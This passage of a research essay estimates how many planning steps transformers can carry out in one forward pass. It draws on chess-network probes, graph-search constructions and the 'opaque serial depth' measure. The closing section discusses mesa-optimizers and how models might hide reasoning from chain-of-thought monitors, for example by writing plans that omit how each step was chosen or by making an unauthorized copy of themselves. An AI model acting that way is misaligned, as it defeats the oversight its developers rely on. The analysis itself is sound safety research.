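It is harder to determine how the later moves reach their squares. Layers 0 to 11 are enough to work out seven moves at one move per layer, and the piece-movement heads are in the right places to do so, but there is also room for a faster method. Counting how many moves a probe can read after each layer could distinguish the two methods, as with the permutation task. In Cruz's tests, probe accuracy rose gradually through the layers and generally peaked at layer 13. This doesn't show which method the network uses, because average accuracy would rise gradually with either one if the network finds the same move early in some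 positions and late in others.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) offers indirect evidence from another network, Maia-3, which has eight layers, imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and calculated the average layer of the heads that mattered for a move. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper for forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once.

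In positions with a forced mate, Litman compared this shift for the winning move with the shift for the best other move. The difference was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, which are within the margin of error of one another. If every extra move took another layer, the difference would probably grow with longer mates. The results are only weak evidence against one move per layer, because the measure shows how the skill setting changes the network's use of depth, not which layer finds the mate.

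Lin and colleagues describe BT4's reasoning as parallel, meaning that it evaluates different candidate moves side by side. They approximated each layer with a large set of simple features, only a few of which are active at a time, and traced which ones affected each candidate. The 100 most influential features for each of the two leading moves overlapped by 7% on average, and by only 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. This overlap doesn't show how many layers BT4 needs to look ahead along a single line of moves. They also found lookahead in the puzzle with the knight on g6, where features for a rook attack on h4 were active and a feature in layer 14 passed that information to g6.

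### Search or pattern recognition

One reading of these results is that the network searches by picking out a few promising lines, working out where the pieces would go, checking the consequences and sending the result back to the first move. In support of this reading, interfering with a future move, or blocking the heads that trace a piece's future moves, changes the choice of first move, and damaging one line can strengthen a competing line.

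The other reading is that the network recognizes whole tactical patterns. If a knight sacrifice on g6 with a rook ready to reach h4 is one familiar pattern, the third move would be readable because it is part of that pattern. Damaging the vector at h4 would break the pattern, which would lower the odds of the sacrifice just as disrupting a search would. The differences between types of capture, and the much stronger role of L12H12 when a mate is near, fit this reading well. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

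The network could also recognize a candidate move by its pattern and then check a few of the moves that would follow. Being able to read a future move from the vectors is the weakest evidence for search, since we would expect this whether the network searches or only recognizes patterns.

Unfamiliar positions are a better test, because the rules still apply there but familiar patterns may not. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, to choose moves without search. They removed from its training data all positions that can only arise after a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. The network solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with these unfamiliar sets of pieces.

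The network did worse on more unusual boards. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, an engine that searches explicitly, the network came third at standard chess. With shuffled starting positions it came fifth of six, and in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against a version of Stockfish adapted for variants. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

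This suggests that the network relies heavily on familiar positions, but it doesn't rule out search. A network that searches still has to judge the positions at the end of each line, and that judgement could fail on strange boards even if the search worked. Mészáros and colleagues also didn't look for future moves inside the network.

Testing the network on forced mates would avoid the problem of judgement, because the rules define checkmate. Researchers could build mates in two to five on boards unlike any in the training games, and match them with ordinary mates of the same length and with a similar number of legal moves. If the network searches, its accuracy should fall about equally on both kinds of board as the mates get longer, and interfering with the third move's square should still change the first move on the unfamiliar boards. If it recognizes patterns, it should still find many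 mates in one on the unfamiliar boards but do much worse on longer mates.

A second test would replace the vector at the third move's square with one that encodes a different, harmless third move. A network that searches should then drop the sacrifice and choose the best move for the changed line. Cruz's experiment with rival lines is the closest existing test, but its replacement only weakens one line and does not give the network a new one to evaluate.

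## From number of layers to planning horizon

The 64-layer models that Xu and colleagues trained could not learn to look more than five edges ahead, although in theory 40 layers are enough to search a graph far too big for any prompt. A calculation for one model shows which limits matter. The model has 60 layers, a width of 5,376 and room for 128,000 tokens, which makes it close to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers.

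### How many layers are left for searching

The early layers have to join up numbers split across several tokens, work out that the prompt describes a graph, and copy each edge's start node to the position of its end node. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) calls the joining of tokens *detokenization* and treats it as the first stage of every forward pass. Later layers build up features, turn them into candidate next tokens, and finally sharpen the choice. Ten layers seems a generous guess for how many a large model would use to read a list of edges.

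Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time and recorded how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but affected the predicted token just as much. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the answer separately, whereas a search needs layers that build on each other.

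Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point where this change happens in Qwen2.5 models, including several with 64 layers. They compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the vector already in the stream. A layer whose output points against that vector removes some of what it holds, while one that points along it reinforces it. In the 64-layer models, the switch from removing to reinforcing came at layers 42 to 46. By two other measures, which track how early the final prediction takes shape, the change came at layers 55 to 61. The models did not use noticeably more layers on harder problems or after being trained to reason at length.

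The earlier estimate, scaled to 60 layers, falls at about layer 42. Subtracting ten layers for reading leaves 32, or roughly 30, for looking ahead. With the later estimate and a quicker start, there might be 50.

These measures describe how models handle ordinary text and mathematics problems, and a search might make better use of late layers. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), models already settle easy tokens such as function words early and use later layers to recall facts and reason. But a language model's layers serve many tasks, while the small network of Saparov and colleagues could devote all six of its layers to searching. Csordás and colleagues also found that layers in a deep Qwen model correspond to those at the same relative depth in a shallower one. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers, so a 60-layer model may not have twice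 as many search steps as a 30-layer one.

### What 30 layers can reach

If each layer follows one edge, 30 layers can trace 30 hops back from the goal. On a star graph, that is enough to find the first move when each branch has 31 edges. The number of layers is the limit here because the search tracks only one vertex at a time.

Memory runs out sooner in the puzzle with three moves per state, where the search has to store its whole frontier. At 16 bits per number, one vector holds 86,016 bits, enough for 860 states if each takes 100 bits to describe. There are 729 states after six moves and 2,187 after seven, so a search at one token position can go six moves deep. Each further move takes three times as many positions. Even six moves may be optimistic, since the feedforward part of a Gemma 3 27B layer has 21,504 neurons, or about 30 for each of the 729 new states.

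With pointer doubling, the prompt's length, rather than the number of layers, limits how far a model can look ahead on a star. A prompt of 128,000 tokens has room for two branches of about 21,000 edges each, and pointer doubling covers them in 16 layers.

For general directed graphs, Ma and Sojoudi's network needs 19 numbers per vertex, so a width of 5,376 has room for 282 vertices. The longest path in such a graph has 281 edges and takes 12 layers, so width is the limit and 18 of the 30 layers are spare. A tighter encoding would fit more vertices, because recording whether a vertex is reachable takes a single bit. In the puzzle, the same width would cover only four moves, since 121 states are within four moves of the start and 364 are within five. Doubling does worse than one-step search here because it stores what every state can reach, while one-step search stores only the frontier.

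These doubling figures assume that every position can attend to every other, and the figure for general graphs also assumes a feedforward step that keeps the stored counts small. A left-to-right model would need several copies of the edge list in its input. Positions in the second copy could attend to every edge in the first and store two-hop paths, and positions in the third could store four-hop paths, with one more copy needed for each further doubling.

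| Search | Task | Horizon | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop per layer | star in the prompt | 31 edges | layers |
| One hop per layer | puzzle with three moves per state | 6 moves | width |
| Doubling | star in the prompt | about 21,000 edges | length of the prompt |
| Doubling | any directed graph in the prompt | 281 edges | width |
| Doubling | puzzle with three moves per state | 4 moves | width |
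| Measured in Qwen3-32B, 64 layers | star in the prompt | 5 edges in training, 8 in testing | training |

The measured horizon is far shorter than layers, width or prompt length would allow on the same task, so training must be the limit. A six-layer network trained on a mix of distances reached a lookahead of 20. The chess network, which had hints to learn from, showed clear lookahead to the fifth move and only weak signs of lookahead to the seventh. For a current model of about this size, a reasonable estimate is five to eight steps in one forward pass, if the problem offers no hints and the model has not practised on shorter versions of it. Better training could raise this a long way before the number of layers became the limit.

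### Opaque serial depth

Layer counts are hard to compare across model designs because there is no agreed definition of a layer. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more general measure called *opaque serial depth*. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can carry out without producing anything people can read.

The definition of opaque serial depth treats everything the model computes, from the prompt to the last token of the answer, as one large circuit. Each gate performs a simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function to one number. Some points in the circuit count as interpretable, normally the tokens in the prompt and in the model's output. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one interpretable point to the next, in the shallowest circuit that computes the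 same function. This circuit's size may grow only as a fixed power of the number of weights.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The procedure starts at each interpretable point, adds up the operations along every path and stops at the next interpretable point. A sum of $n$ numbers counts as $\log_2 n$ operations, rounded up, because a tree of pairwise additions can compute it in that many rounds. For example, in a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, the first hidden layer multiplies and then applies an activation function, which makes two operations. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the activation function, for four more. The output multiplies and adds in two rounds, for three more and a total of nine.

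In an ordinary transformer, the longest opaque path (a chain of computation that doesn't pass through written tokens) is about as long in a thousand-token answer as in a single forward pass. Later tokens can read the vectors that earlier tokens left behind, but each layer reads only what the layers below it produced. A result from layer 40 can therefore reach only layers 41 and above in later passes, unless the model writes it out.

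For the Gemma 3 models, the calculation by hand gives these upper bounds at the maximum prompt length.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth | Operations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

Doubling the length of the prompt adds only 20 operations to the largest model's total. A program that automates the calculation gives figures 27% to 29% higher because it misses some ways to merge operations.

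Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer contains many feedforward networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Their example had 91 billion weights, of which 11 billion were active at a time. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for it, well below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a conventional model with about as many active weights. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower opaque serial depth, because the experts run side by side and adding more of them makes a model bigger without making it much deeper. But the comparison is not controlled. The mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which accounts for a factor of 1.7 of the 2.75-fold difference in depth. The prompt was also 512 tokens for one model and 128,000 for the other, though this matters little.

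### Why thousands of operations are not thousands of steps

An opaque serial depth of 11,662 does not mean that Gemma 3 27B can plan 11,662 steps ahead, or anything like it. Most of the operations are rounds of adding up long sums inside a single lookup. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer under their own version of the measure:

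$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width and $S$ the length of the input. For the 60-layer model, this comes to 86 operations per layer and 5,160 in total. A network that follows one edge per layer therefore spends 86 dependent operations on each hop.

The total also depends on what counts as one operation. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, which lets them pack two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers into one value and merge several steps into one. For the same network, Gemma 3 1B, their bound is 1,954, less than half of 4,490.

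Some operations on the longest path have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 61 layers, runs a small normalization procedure twice in each layer, which adds about 12,200 operations to the path. The procedure takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can hardly help the model plan. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting high figure a flaw in their definition.

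The choice of interpretable points can matter even more. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the same program to DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole block of text over many passes. The bound is 608,016 if the states between passes don't count as interpretable, but 23,571 if they do, which is about the same as the 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model.

Sheffield and colleagues settle such questions with a rule that developers can apply before training. A token counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to use it as people do and later design changes did not give it another kind of meaning. Tokens still count as readable if reinforcement learning happens to garble the chain of thought, so a low figure does not guarantee that people will understand what the model writes.

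Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on the number of dependent operations, but it doesn't convert into a number of planning steps. A shallow network can look hundreds of hops ahead by repeatedly doubling the length of the paths it has computed, while a deep one may have learned to look only five hops ahead. The measure is more useful for comparing designs, particularly for identifying those that could run far more hidden steps than current models.

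### Writing the search out

Each written token begins a new forward pass, so a model that reliably follows five hops per pass could trace a chain of 1,000 hops by writing about 200 vertices. But Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token holds at most 18 bits, compared with 86,016 bits in a vector. Text is therefore a practical way to pass on a single vertex, but passing on a table of which vertices can be reached from which others would be very slow.

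Depth-first search suits this channel because its only memory is the list of vertices it has visited, which the written path already contains. The two-layer network that Ma and Sojoudi built takes one step of the search per token. After the copying layer, a second layer with two heads chooses the move:

- The forward head finds the edges that leave the current vertex and adds a score to each vertex they lead to. It also subtracts the same amount for every vertex in the written path, so only unvisited vertices keep their score.
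- The backtracking head looks at every earlier move into or out of the current vertex. Each finished trip to a child and back cancels out, which leaves a smaller score on the vertex from which the search first arrived.

The network moves to an adjacent unvisited vertex if there is one and otherwise backs up. If it tries vertex 7 first on the star with branches of eight edges, it writes eight moves down the wrong branch to 15, eight back to 5 and eight down the right branch to 9, 24 in total.

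Ma and Sojoudi's deeper network first checks whether any unvisited child has the goal within reach. With six layers, the number it needs on this star, it goes straight to node 11 and writes only the eight correct moves. With five layers, both children fail the check. If the search then tries the lower-numbered child first, it writes the same 24 moves as the two-layer network, so raising the lookahead from 2 to 5 does not shorten the search on this star.

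A longer lookahead can even add a wrong turn. Suppose the search goes from vertex 1 to vertex 3 in a graph with edges 1 → 2, 1 → 3 and 2 → 1. With three layers, the lookahead is 2, so a child passes if the goal is at most one hop away from it. Only vertex 3 passes, and the search finishes in one move. With four layers, the lookahead is 3, and vertex 2 also passes because the goal is two hops away through vertex 1. The network picks the lower-numbered child, so it moves to 2, returns to 1 because 2 has no unvisited children, and then moves to 3, taking three moves instead of one.

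This happens because the check also counts paths through visited vertices. Ma and Sojoudi analyze a stronger rule that always picks the child with the shortest remaining path through unvisited vertices. For a graph with $n$ reachable vertices and a lookahead of $L$, the shortest path divided by the number of moves written is, in the worst case,

$$\frac{L+1}{2n-L-3} \qquad \text{when } n \ge L+2,$$

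and 1 when the graph is smaller than that. With 1,024 vertices and a lookahead of 129, which takes ten layers, the search may still write 1,916 moves to reach a goal 130 edges away. They do not show that their network can follow this stronger rule.

Their result about learning covers only the two-layer search, not the extra layers that look ahead. They fixed the first layer, and in the second they trained only the weights that determine which positions attend to which. All the training examples used one small graph under different vertex names, and each came with a correct search trace, so the network got feedback on every move. They proved that idealized gradient descent, starting from small, specially chosen weights, brings the error towards zero for every graph with the same number of vertices. In a test on 300 random graphs with 16 vertices, the trained network eventually chose a valid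 move in all 64,325 situations.

The written search is thus the part that models learn easily, as it was when Xu and colleagues had models write the path back from the goal. This fits the finding that models trained to reason at length use no more of their layers per token than their base models do.

### Could a short horizon hide an optimizer?

Gradient descent searches for weights that reduce a loss. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered what would happen if the resulting network also ran a search, looking through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective might match the training objective on the training data but differ from it elsewhere, in which case the network would competently pursue the wrong goal.

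A short planning horizon would make it easier to notice an AI system planning something harmful. Sheffield and colleagues argue that many worrying actions, such as an AI system setting up an unauthorized copy of itself, seem to need a long series of reasoning steps that depend on one another. If a forward pass can carry out only a few of these steps, the rest must go through the chain of thought, where a monitor can read them. Xu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their results on star graphs, provided the same limits hold for other kinds of reasoning.

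That condition is doubtful because their limits come from training on final answers alone, and a much smaller network trained on mixed distances had a far longer horizon. Written plans can also omit how each step was chosen. In Ma and Sojoudi's network, the text shows the search going from 5 to 11 but not the check that selected 11. A model could write out a full plan and still choose each step by a standard that isn't in the text.

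Some evidence suggests that models have trouble falsifying text they depend on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models that needed their chain of thought struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor while still doing the task well. They expect that fine-tuning could eventually teach models to do both. Sheffield and colleagues add that current frontier models already have fairly strong control over what they write, and that GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than OpenAI's earlier models, for unclear reasons.

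The argument from a short horizon also assumes that steps are small. A plan such as "build a prototype, test it, fix the faults, release it" has four steps but may take months to carry out. If a network can represent each step as one action, a lookahead of four or five actions covers the whole plan. The network can work out the details of each step when it gets there, again with a short lookahead.

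Such a plan is only as good as the network's predictions of what each step leads to. If the network was trained on thousands of projects, it can treat "test it" as a single move with a predictable result, much as a chess network might treat a familiar sacrifice. In an unfamiliar situation, it would have to search through the smaller actions within that step to check whether the step can work, which makes the search long again. Abstraction therefore helps most with plans that resemble ones in the training data. This limits novel schemes, though much of what people do also consists of familiar steps.

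A network could also search without much depth by comparing many plans at once. Picking the best of 1,000 scores takes ten rounds of pairwise comparison, while a single layer of the 60-layer model contains about 86 dependent operations. A network that proposed 1,000 plans, scored them in parallel and chose the one with the highest score would fit Hubinger and colleagues' description. The chess model BT4, which evaluates candidate moves in parallel, may already do something like this on a small scale.

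Sheffield and colleagues reply that a model can consider many strategies in parallel but may still have to develop one of them serially, revising it as problems turn up. The number of candidate plans is also a limit. With three options at each step, 1,000 plans cover every possible plan of six steps but fewer than 2% of those with ten. For longer plans, the network depends on proposing good candidates, and a well-trained network might be good at that.

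Sheffield and colleagues estimate that, on current trends, the depth of ordinary transformers will double every three to four years. On the same trends, the number of weights active for each token will more than double every year. If so, the number of plans a model can consider in parallel will grow much faster than the number of dependent steps it can take.

A short horizon is therefore the best protection against hidden plans that are long and unfamiliar, with each step depending on the result of the last. It does little to rule out a network that picks among familiar plans according to an objective its developers did not intend, because this choice takes hardly any lookahead.
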